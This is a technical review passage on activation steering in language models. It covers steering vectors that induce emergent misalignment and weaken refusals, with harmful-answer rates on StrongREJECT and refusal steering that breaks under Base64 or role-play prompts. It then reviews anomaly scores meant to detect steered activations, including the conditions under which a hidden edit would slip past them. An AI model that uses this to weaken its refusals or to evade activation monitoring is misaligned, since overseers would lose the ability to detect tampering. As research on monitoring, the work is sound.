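### Harmful answers that stay coherent

Side effects can also make a model less safe. In 2025 researchers reported that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could have the same effect. They trained a copy of a model on insecure code and ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 programming requests. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations and added the result to the original model as a steering vector.

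They then gave the models harmful requests that had nothing to do with code. They counted an answer only if one judge rated it harmful and it scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 requests, the six models gave such answers to between 0% and 3% of requests without steering, and to between 11% and 58% with it. In every case, the original model with steering gave more coherent harmful answers than the copy trained on insecure code. One possible reason is that they steered at several layers, with three times the average shift that the training had caused.

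Both benchmarks in the study consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that the vector weakened refusals. The original work on emergent misalignment tested models on open-ended questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the paper gives 23% in one place and 34% in another for what appears to be the same setup with Qwen3.5-27B.

In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues added the vector at the first sixteen layers and varied the strength. The most harmful strength was in the middle of the range.

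| Steering strength | Coherent harmful answers | Average coherence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 94 |
| 2.5 | 37.4% | not given |
| 3 | 12.8% | 26 |
| 5 | 0% | 4 |

The model gave no coherent harmful answers at strength 5 because it gave almost no coherent answers at all, with only four of its 313 replies passing the coherence test. An evaluator who looked only at the rate of harmful answers would mistake this broken model for a safe one. An operator who raised the strength until the text began to lose coherence would pass through the most dangerous setting before reaching that point.

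As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code. At the same strength and layers as in their main test, the resulting vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and 612 of 613 answers were coherent. The vector's content therefore seems to matter, and steering does not automatically weaken refusals. However, the researchers did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so if training on secure code changed the activations less, the secure-code vector also pushed them less at strength 3.

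### Capability, and control that depends on the prompt

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering under conditions closer to those an operator faces. They chose one steering strength for each method on a separate set of questions and kept it fixed. To pass the three tests, called gates, a method had to produce the target behaviour on ordinary prompts, keep the model's scores on general tests close to their unsteered level, and keep working when the prompts changed. All the tests used multiple-choice questions.

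Some steering reduced capability only slightly. The nearest case to honesty steering was a set of questions about hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. With a difference-of-means vector, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the answer that the benchmark counts as correct 84% of the time, up from 58%. Averaged over all eight behaviours in the benchmark, the same method barely changed the Llama models' scores on four general tests of reading, knowledge and language. Inference-Time Intervention, a method designed to make models more truthful, did slightly better on the hallucination questions, at 88%. However, when Ding and colleagues used it to steer refusal, it failed the capability test in all four models they compared.

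To explain the difference, Ding and colleagues estimated the direction in activation space that most shifts the model toward correct answers and away from wrong ones on the general tests. They then measured how closely each steering vector aligned with it. The vectors that reduced capability more seemed to align more closely with this direction, though the comparison covers only a few cases. If this explanation is right, a steering vector can damage a capability by moving the activation along a direction the capability depends on, even if the activation stays within its normal range.

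Control was fragile when the prompts changed. The changes were asking the model to play a role, rephrasing the template around the question, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Role-play weakened steering on the hallucination questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat but strengthened refusal steering in the 13-billion-parameter version. Base64 nearly always weakened steering. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered the average probability of the target answer on the refusal questions from 0.77 to 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give.

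That drop may have little to do with steering, because a small model may be unable to read Base64. Comparing steered answers on encoded and plain questions cannot show whether steering or the encoding caused it. The robustness score also favours methods that had little effect in the first place, because it divides the probability of the target answer under the changed prompts by the probability under ordinary ones. Of the eight combinations of model and method tested on the refusal questions, only difference-of-means steering in Gemma-7B passed. Its worst score was 0.83, but the probability had fallen from 0.58 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

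None of the eight combinations passed the test of control on ordinary prompts either. To pass, a combination had to produce a high enough level of the target behaviour, clearly improve on the unsteered model and give stable results across questions. The result depends on the thresholds the researchers chose, but it shows that a good average can hide failures. They also report a case in which steering shifted the model's internal state in a consistent direction across inputs, even when the prompts changed, but did not control its answers.

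### Predicting when steering has no effect or backfires

Some steering vectors barely work. In *Why Steering Works*, a difference-of-means vector raised Gemma's accuracy on the psychopathy questions only from 50% to 53%, while vectors trained by other methods reached 97% or more at the same layer. Other vectors work on average but have the opposite of the intended effect on some questions. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality.

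Braun measured how strongly a model leans toward the target behaviour on each question by taking the logit of the answer token that shows the behaviour and subtracting the logit of the other answer token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If steering lowers this difference, it has pushed the model away from the target behaviour, and Braun calls the question anti-steerable. Braun uses the share of anti-steerable questions as a measure of unreliability.

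Two properties of the examples used to build a steering vector predicted how reliably it would work. One is how consistently the examples point in the same direction. Braun measured this with the cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

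If two pairs in a two-dimensional space both give the difference (1, 0), the steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with each difference is 1. If the pairs instead give (1, 2) and (1, −2), the steering vector is still (1, 0), but its cosine similarity with each difference is only about 0.45, so it describes neither pair well. Behaviours whose examples agreed more closely were more reliably steerable.

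The other property is how much the two groups of examples overlap. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two group means and measured the gap between the means relative to the spread within each group. Steering was less reliable when the groups overlapped heavily along this line. Such groups may still be easy to separate in another direction, so the overlap does not mean that the model fails to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

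Bodin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1. One rule for selecting examples reduced the average gap between the two groups from 2.7 to 2.0 standard deviations. A vector built with this rule broke 41% of prompts before changing the answer cleanly, compared with 3% for a vector built from the whole collection. The smaller gap may not be the only cause, because the rule also drew the two groups from different sources, so the vector partly captured differences between datasets.

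An operator can compute both of Braun's measures before steering anything. But they describe a whole set of questions, so they can indicate that a vector is likely to backfire on some questions, but not which ones.

### Which failures an unusualness score could catch

Incoherent text is the failure a site score is most likely to catch, because text breaks down as steering gets stronger, and any reasonable measure of unusualness should eventually rise too. But the score would have to account for direction. At strength 10, a score based only on how far steering moved the activation would give the harmless random direction the same value as the refusal vector, which broke 78% of answers. The score would also need to offer something that reading the output does not, such as an earlier warning or a way to limit the strength in advance, which a later section discusses.

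Whether a score can detect lost capability depends on what causes the loss. If the later layers fail because the activation is unlike any they received in training, as *Why Steering Works* assumes, a score could flag the problem even while the text stays fluent. If the vector interferes with a direction that the capability uses, as Ding and colleagues suggest, the activation may look ordinary throughout, so a score could miss the problem.

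Side effects are even harder to detect. When Tülu 3 refused ordinary instructions at strength 4, its steered activations may have stayed in a natural region, as in the earlier bread recipe example, in which case a score would not flag them. Activations steered with the insecure-code vector might score as unusual at strength 3, but so might those steered with the secure-code vector, which did no harm. Neither study measured how typical the steered activations were, so these remain possibilities. Testing the steered model on harmful and harmless requests would reveal side effects more directly.

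An unusualness score gives almost no information about whether steering had the intended effect. If a vector is too weak to change an answer, the activation stays close to its natural value and scores as normal. If a vector backfires, the activation may be just as typical as on a question where the same vector works. Braun's measures and a comparison with the unsteered model on the same question are better for finding these failures.

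## Distance scores at the steered layer

A site score compares an activation with natural activations from the same layer. A researcher first runs the unedited model on reference text, then either stores the resulting activations or reduces them to a few statistics. The scores in this section differ mainly in how much of this data they keep. The simplest keeps only the typical length of an activation, and the most resource-intensive keeps every activation.

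### Vector norm

The norm of an activation is its length:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

where d is the number of components. To turn it into a score, a researcher computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the norms in the reference text and measures |‖h‖ − m| / s.

This works only if natural norms vary little within a layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured them in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. The standard deviation was 7% to 13% of the mean in the first three layers and 2% to 8% in the later layers.

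Norms differ far more between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average norms at roughly the twentieth layer of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in a small Gemma model and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen model, generated tokens had a much lower average norm (about 840) than prompt tokens, so a score fitted to prompts could flag ordinary generated text.

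Some researchers now set or report steering strength relative to the activation norm, which makes strengths easier to compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds a vector whose length is a chosen fraction of the current activation's norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides the size of the edit by the typical norm at that layer. These ratios describe the edit rather than the resulting activation, so computing them requires knowing the edit.

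The norm measures an activation's length but not its direction. If an activation has length 35 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the new length is √(35² + 5²), or about 35.4. This 1% increase is smaller than the natural spread in any layer of Llama. Some steering methods rotate the activation, or rescale it to its original length after the edit, so the norm doesn't change.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared edits that distorted the activation equally. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In the Qwen model, they either subtracted three of these directions together or moved the activation along a random direction. Both edits made the activation about 1.5 times as long and turned it by the same angle, so a norm score cannot distinguish them. Subtracting the three directions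 produced placeholder text where the content should have been in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction. Suppose activations had only two components, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Moving a Euclidean distance of 5 from the mean along the first component gives a Mahalanobis distance of 5/10 = 0.5, and natural activations often go that far. Moving the same distance along the second component gives 5/1 = 5, which natural activations very rarely reach.

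With more components, which may be correlated, the formula is

D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. The last expression is a sum over the principal components, where yᵢ is the position of h − μ along the i-th component and λᵢ is the variance of the reference activations along it.

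The method came to language models from image classifiers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computed a mean for each class of image and one covariance shared by all classes, then scored each new image by its distance from the nearest class mean. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) applied the same distance to transformers that classify text, where it beat ordinary distance by a wide margin.

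Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, traced the distance's success to directions in which natural data barely vary. They tested a classifier of everyday objects on photographs of house numbers, which it had not seen in training. The Mahalanobis distance detected these photographs with an AUROC of 0.94, whether it used class means or a single overall mean. The nine principal components with the most variance held about 70% of the variance and nearly all the information needed to tell the classes apart, but using only those nine lowered the AUROC to 0.88. Using only the other 503 kept it at 0.94.

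If activations in language models behave the same way, the distance will increase most for edits along directions in which activations vary little on ordinary text. A difference-of-means vector between two common kinds of prompt may point largely along directions in which activations vary a lot, in which case adding it would increase the distance only slightly.

Class means help when natural activations form separate clusters, because a point halfway between two clusters may be close to the overall mean but far from both cluster means. A chat model has no fixed classes, so someone has to choose the groups. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), which a later section covers, groups prompts by whether they elicit the target behaviour.

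Sharing one covariance between groups is also a simplification. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) compared 1,000 classes of images and found that their covariances differed more than sampling error could explain. They therefore estimate a covariance for each class but pull the estimates towards a common one. They also analyse relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. An input then counts as unusual only if no class fits it much better than that single Gaussian does.

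### Estimating the covariance

The covariance matrix of 4,096-dimensional activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the reference text supplies 4,096 activations or fewer, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and the formula divides by zero. A somewhat larger sample avoids this but still underestimates the smallest variances, which affect the score most.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler one:

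Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρ·λ̄·I

S is the plain estimate, λ̄ is the average variance, and I is the identity matrix, so the second term adds the same variance in every direction. Ledoit–Wolf is a common procedure for choosing the mixing weight ρ from the data. In the two-dimensional example, a weight of 0.1 changes the variances from 100 and 1 to about 95 and 6. The shift of 5 along the second component then scores about 2 instead of 5. Shrinkage makes the score more stable but less sensitive in the low-variance directions, which contributed most to detection in Kamoi and Kobayashi's results.

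The tradeoff can still be worthwhile. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that more robust covariance estimates consistently beat the plain estimate when examples are scarce.

Another option is to estimate fewer numbers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, keep 200 principal components and treat everything outside them as if it had the smallest variance they kept. The diagonal Mahalanobis distance requires even fewer numbers because it stores only the variance of each activation coordinate and ignores correlations. If two coordinates nearly always rise together, it will miss an activation in which one rises and the other falls, each by an ordinary amount.

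The distance can also reflect an activation's length rather than how unusual its content is. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that in several image classifiers, inputs with short activations scored as normal whether or not they resembled the training data. The detector therefore missed some very strange inputs, such as plain black images, which often produce short activations. Rescaling every activation to length one before fitting and scoring improved detection consistently across 44 models. For steering, the same correction would hide any edit that changes only the activation's length.

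### How 4,096 dimensions can hide a large shift

Suppose natural activations follow the 4,096-dimensional standard Gaussian from the earlier thin-shell example. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the squared components, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 4,307.

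Suppose an operator shifts activations by 10 standard deviations along one direction. The mean squared coordinate in that direction rises from 1 to 101 and the other 4,095 don't change, so the mean squared distance rises from 4,096 to 4,196. That is still 111 below the threshold, so the test catches only about 12% of the shifted activations. It would catch half if the shift were about 14.5 standard deviations.

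If the steering direction v is known, a much better test is available:

z = vᵀ(h − μ) / σ_v

where v has length one and σ_v is the natural standard deviation along it. A threshold of 2.33 again gives a false positive rate of 1%. But shifted activations now average 10, so the test misses fewer than one in a trillion. The first test did so badly because it added up random variation from 4,095 directions that the edit had not touched.

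An operator knows the steering direction and can use this test to measure how far the edit goes beyond the natural range. Someone looking for hidden steering would have to guess the direction. They could test 1,000 candidates and keep the overall false positive rate at 1% by raising the threshold for each to about 4.3, which a shift of 10 easily exceeds. But at least one candidate has to point roughly the right way. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so a shift of 10 along one produces a shift of only about 0.16 along the other.

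The variance of real activations is less even across directions than this Gaussian's, and a modest shift can be many standard deviations in a direction with little natural variance. The Gaussian still shows why a fixed threshold is risky. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, by default flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. That would flag about 5% of natural activations in one dimension, but in 100 dimensions a typical Gaussian activation has a distance of 10. Setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out natural activations' scores avoids this problem.

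### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance describes natural activations by a mean and a covariance, which suits an oval cloud better than a curve or a set of scattered clusters. A nearest-neighbour score assumes no shape. It stores the reference activations and measures the average distance to the k closest ones:

d_k(h) = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖h − sⱼ‖

where s₁ to s_k are the k stored activations closest to h.

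Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested a variant on image classifiers. It rescales every activation to length one, then uses only the distance to the k-th neighbour. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29% of unfamiliar images across five sets, and the Mahalanobis distance 38%. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets but accepted 84% of the images in one of the others, photographs of places, so which score works best depends on the kind of anomaly.

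Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, used the averaged score on LLaVA v1.5 7B, a language model that answers questions about images. They stored final-layer activations from normal runs and set the threshold at a high percentile of those activations' scores. They then examined a correction meant to stop the model from describing objects that aren't in the image. It pushes the activation away from the one the model computes for a distorted copy of the image. The score rose with the strength of the push and exceeded the threshold when the push was strong.

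Zhuang and colleagues attribute a loss of accuracy to this departure. On one part of a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which objects an image contains, the correction lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 88.9% to 87.6%. But in a second model, Qwen3-VL 8B, it raised accuracy on the hardest part from 80.0% to 81.4%. The distances and accuracies were measured separately, so they don't show that the answers that went wrong had the most distant activations.

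Setting a threshold this way requires leaving each stored activation out of its own search. Otherwise it is counted as its own neighbour at distance zero, which makes natural scores too low and causes extra false alarms later.

The score has two other weaknesses. It depends on how well the stored text covers natural use, so activations from a Welsh poem may have no close neighbours in a collection drawn from English prose. It is also less sensitive to shifts in high dimensions. In the Gaussian example, two natural activations are typically about 90.5 apart, and shifting one of them by 10 raises the distance only to about 91.

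### Distance from a principal subspace

A principal subspace is the flat region spanned by the directions in which natural activations vary most. The residual is the part of an activation that lies outside it:

r(h) = ‖(h − μ) − VVᵀ(h − μ)‖

where the columns of V are the principal components the researcher keeps. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance, and set the threshold at a percentile of the residuals on held-out data. (Their version omits the mean.) Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, used a similar residual for image classifiers. They combined it with the classifier's outputs, because the residual ignores which class an image resembles.

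In the two-dimensional example, suppose the researcher keeps only the component with variance 100. A shift of 5 along the other component leaves a residual of 5, but a shift of 500 along the kept component, which is 50 standard deviations, leaves a residual of zero. Sjögren and Trygg describe a second score that detects shifts of this kind, the Mahalanobis distance within the subspace. It needs only a small covariance matrix, so zero variances are easy to avoid.

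A flat subspace can also contain regions where natural activations never occur. For example, the plane that contains the loop of weekdays also contains its empty middle, where the residual is zero. A local residual can detect such gaps. Liu and Chen use a version from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They find the 30 natural activations closest to the edited one, keep the directions that explain 95% of the variance among these neighbours, and measure the edited activation's distance from the flat patch these directions define. For a point inside the loop, the closest activations lie along one short stretch of it, so the patch follows that stretch and the point lies some distance from the patch.

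However, thirty neighbours can define at most 29 directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions natural activations may also have large local residuals. Researchers must therefore set the threshold from natural activations scored the same way. A later section reports how these scores performed when Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models.

The table gives approximate computing requirements for one layer with activations of 4,096 numbers. The estimates are based on 200 principal components for the subspace and a full search through 100,000 stored activations for the nearest neighbours.

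| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2 | 4 thousand |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 8 thousand | 8 thousand |
| Global subspace residual | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| Full Mahalanobis | 17 million | 17 million |
| Nearest neighbour | 410 million | 410 million |

A model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications per token, so a full nearest-neighbour search adds only about 5% more compute for each layer scored. Approximate search methods reduce this further. A local residual requires the same search plus a small calculation on the neighbours. Compute is therefore rarely a reason to prefer a weaker score, unless the operator scores many layers.

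### Choosing the layer

For a given text, an edit at layer 13 has no effect on earlier layers, so a score computed at layer 5 cannot detect it. The operator can score the edited layer, but anyone looking for unannounced steering has to choose a layer without knowing which one was edited.

Research on classifiers suggests that no single layer suits every anomaly. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks on chest X-rays and measured the distance at dozens of points in each. One network, trained only on patients without pacemakers, had to flag X-rays that showed a pacemaker. The AUROC was 0.57 at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure the distance, and 0.75 at the best point. Another network, trained only on men, had to flag X-rays of women. The best point for this task was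 different, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 at the last hidden layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) likewise found that the last layer was rarely best for text.

These best results are optimistic, because finding the best layer requires examples of the anomaly. Lee and colleagues combined the scores of all layers, using known anomalies to learn each layer's weight. Anthony and Kamnitsas propose separate detectors at several depths. This catches more kinds of anomaly but can multiply false alarms, since ten detectors that each flag 1% of acceptable cases could together flag up to 10%.

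*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) combines scores from all layers and needs no examples of misbehaviour. It computes a diagonal Mahalanobis score for the change in the activation at each layer, then puts the scores on a common scale. It uses 200 normal runs and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to estimate how the scores vary together. A run can then score as unusual when many layers deviate slightly but none stands out.

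All of these methods were developed to detect unusual inputs, which can affect a network from its first layer onwards. A steering edit is applied at a known layer, so the best layer for detecting it may be different.

### When steering pulls activations towards the average

Most distance detectors flag activations that are too far from natural ones, but in a study of protein models, strong steering had the opposite effect. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered the 650-million-weight version of ESM-2, a transformer trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. This version's activations have 1,280 components.

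The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector between proteins of high and low solubility and added it at every layer. They then rescaled each activation to its original length, so a norm score computed just afterward would not have detected the change. The model then rewrote existing proteins, replacing every amino acid over ten rounds.

Two other programs evaluated the results. One predicted the probability that each protein was soluble. The other, ESMFold, predicted each protein's folded structure and gave a confidence score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score suggests that the sequence is not a plausible protein.

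To measure how typical the activations were, Zhang and colleagues used a diagonal Mahalanobis score at layer 17, the middle of the network:

M² = (1/L) · Σᵢ Σ_d ((h_{i,d} − μ_d) / σ_d)²

Here L is the length of the protein, i indexes its positions, and d indexes the 1,280 components. The means μ_d and standard deviations σ_d came from about 58 million natural sequences. If the components were independent and Gaussian, the sum at one position would have a mean of 1,280 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,280), or about 51.

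The table shows the results for proteins that started with low solubility, with 128 new sequences at each strength.

| Steering strength | Predicted solubility | Structure confidence | Mahalanobis score M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 1,226 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1,106 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 681 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 642 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 674 |

Predicted solubility tripled while structure confidence halved. In one extreme case, the model produced a chain of only the amino acid glycine. Its predicted solubility was 0.99, but its structure confidence was only 0.35. An operator who checked only solubility, the property being steered, would have counted the chain as a success.

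The Mahalanobis score fell by almost half, so the activations had moved closer to the natural mean. When the researchers steered only at layer 17 and increased the strength further, the score fell to about 600, close to the 604 for random strings of amino acids.

A test that flags only large distances would miss this collapse. Unsteered proteins had a mean score of 1,226 and a standard deviation of 317, so a threshold that allowed 1% false positives would be near 2,000, and a steered sequence that scores 642 is far below that. The test would also rank most of the collapsed sequences as more natural than the unsteered ones, which would push its AUROC below 0.5.

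This happens because natural activations lie in the thin shell described earlier. In the Gaussian example, a natural activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64, while the mean has a distance of 0. Other distance scores can fail in the same way. The mean has no residual from the principal subspace, and it is only about 64 from each natural activation, whereas natural activations are about 90.5 from one another. The mean would therefore appear more typical than any natural activation under a nearest-neighbour score.

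Zhang and colleagues checked the diagonal score against a flow model, which is a learned model of the activation distribution. The next section covers such models. Across 4,400 sequences, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.82. Within single steering settings, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.90. The diagonal score therefore separates intact from collapsed groups about as well as the flow model does, but within a group, the two can rank different sequences as most typical. The diagonal score took 34 milliseconds per sequence, and the flow model took about three seconds.

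The researchers then used the score as a filter, keeping a finished sequence only if it scored at least 1,280 − 51 = 1,229 and rejecting those too close to the mean. The next table shows results for a general sample of proteins, again with 128 sequences per row. The lower half shows results from steering for heat resistance, which the researchers measured as a predicted melting temperature.

| Target and strength | Share kept | Property: all → kept | Structure confidence: all → kept |
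|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility, 0 | 50% | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Solubility, 0.5 | 16% | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.40 → 0.65 |
| Solubility, 1 | 0% | 0.45 → none kept | 0.33 → none kept |
| Solubility, 2 | 27% | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Heat resistance, 0 | 50% | 52.1 °C → 52.1 °C | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Heat resistance, 0.5 | 20% | 56.8 °C → 63.6 °C | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Heat resistance, 1 | 3% | 45.3 °C → too few kept | 0.46 → too few kept |
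| Heat resistance, 2 | 100% | 44.5 °C → 44.5 °C | 0.47 → 0.47 |

At strength 0.5, filtering raised structure confidence substantially for both targets. It also improved the results of steering that followed the gradient of the property predictor instead of a fixed vector. But for solubility, filtered steering at strength 0.5 did worse on both measures than filtering without steering. Moderate steering had lowered predicted solubility on this general sample even before filtering. For heat resistance, compared with the unsteered sequences, steering and filtering together raised the predicted melting temperature by more than 11 degrees but lowered structure confidence somewhat.

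The filter also rejected half of the unsteered sequences, because its threshold was almost exactly their average score. If used to detect steering, it would have a false positive rate of 50%. Some of these rejections may have been justified, since the rejected half had an average structure confidence of about 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the half it kept.

The filter passed every sequence steered for heat resistance at strength 2, even though structure confidence was only 0.47, because the average score had climbed back to 1,398. A two-sided test, which flags scores that are either too low or too high, would probably have missed most of these sequences too, because 1,398 is well within one standard deviation of the unsteered average. As the strength increased, the average score fell from 1,194 to 737 and then rose past its starting point, so it was close to normal at two very different strengths.

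These results rest on computer predictions and cover only one family of protein models, and the solubility predictor was only 65% accurate on test data. The filter also scores each finished sequence by running it through the model again, apparently without steering. If so, the score is based on activations that a real input produces, and a low score is evidence that the protein is unusual but at most indirect evidence that the edited activation was. Chat models may behave differently when steered by simply adding a vector. In the Gaussian example, adding a fixed vector always increases the average squared distance from the mean, although it can bring individual activations closer.

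## Learned models of the activation distribution

The Mahalanobis distance models natural activations as a single Gaussian, which has some empirical support. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that activation values just before each layer's MLP mostly have a single-peaked, roughly Gaussian distribution, apart from a few extreme outliers.

However, activations can be Gaussian in every coordinate without being jointly Gaussian. Suppose activations have two components. The first follows a standard normal distribution, and the second equals the first multiplied by a random sign. Each component is exactly Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the fitted Gaussian is circular. But every activation lies on one of two diagonal lines. The point (1.5, 0) is on neither line, yet its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5.

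*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues that real activations have local structure of this kind. Similar prompts activate a small, largely shared set of concepts, but the set differs between groups of prompts. A single covariance matrix blends these groups together.

A generative model learns the distribution of activations from examples instead of assuming its shape. It can then produce new activations that resemble real ones. Researchers have used such models to correct steered activations and have proposed using them to detect when steering pushes activations off the manifold.

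### The Generative Latent Prior

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind, which they call Generative Latent Priors, on one billion activations each. The activations came from the middle layers of two Llama models processing web pages, one with about one billion weights and the other with about eight billion. Each prior models the activation at one token position, without the activations around it.

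The researchers used flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data. They rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, then mix an activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The noise level t runs from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which leaves only noise. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line with velocity ε − z₀. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts this velocity. Its diffusion loss is the average of

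(1/d) · ‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

where û is the prediction and d is the number of coordinates.

For example, take a single coordinate where the activation is 2 and the noise is −1. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. If the network predicts −3, stepping back from t = 0.5 to t = 0 gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2, the original activation. But an activation of 1 with noise of 0 also gives a mixture of 0.5, so the mixture doesn't determine which pair produced it. The best prediction is the average velocity over all pairs that give this mixture, weighted by how likely each pair is. To predict this average, the network has to learn which activations are common.

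The researchers generate a new activation by starting from pure noise at t = 1 and following the predicted velocities back to t = 0.

The loss fell predictably as they used more compute. For the smaller Llama model, they trained priors with 0.5 to 3.3 billion weights and fitted

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since noise destroys some information for good. Halving the gap to this floor takes about 60 times as much compute. The largest prior has more weights than the language model it describes, and the formula puts its loss at about 0.76.

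### How closely the prior matches real activations

Nobody can judge a generated activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two collections:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

It is zero when the means and covariances match. Two finite samples of real activations differ slightly by chance, so the practical minimum is slightly above zero. The table also includes activations that a sparse autoencoder had reconstructed.

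| Activations compared with real ones | Smaller Llama model | Larger Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by the largest prior | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The prior did better than the autoencoder, even though the prior started from pure noise and the autoencoder from real activations. But the Fréchet distance cannot show that the prior improves on a single Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted to real activations matches their mean and covariance, so its samples should score close to the minimum. In the crossing-lines example, samples from the round cloud would score near zero.

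A second test measured how well a language model works with rebuilt activations. Luo and colleagues mixed each real activation with noise at t = 0.5, used the prior to remove the noise, and put the result back into the larger Llama model. On ordinary web text, this raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder. On the chat version of the model, which neither tool had been trained on, the increases were 0.09 and 0.22. This is better evidence that the prior preserves what later layers need, although the comparison was again with an autoencoder, not a Gaussian.

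### Repairing a steered activation

Luo and colleagues use the same procedure to repair activations after steering:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation and rescale the coordinates as in training.
2. Mix the result with Gaussian noise at t = 0.5.
3. Follow the prior's predicted velocities back to t = 0 in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and pass the activation to the next layer.

The method comes from image editing, where it turns a crude edit into a realistic picture. Adding noise hides fine detail but leaves the broad content, and the prior then fills in detail typical of natural activations. More noise allows a stronger correction but also removes more of the intended edit.

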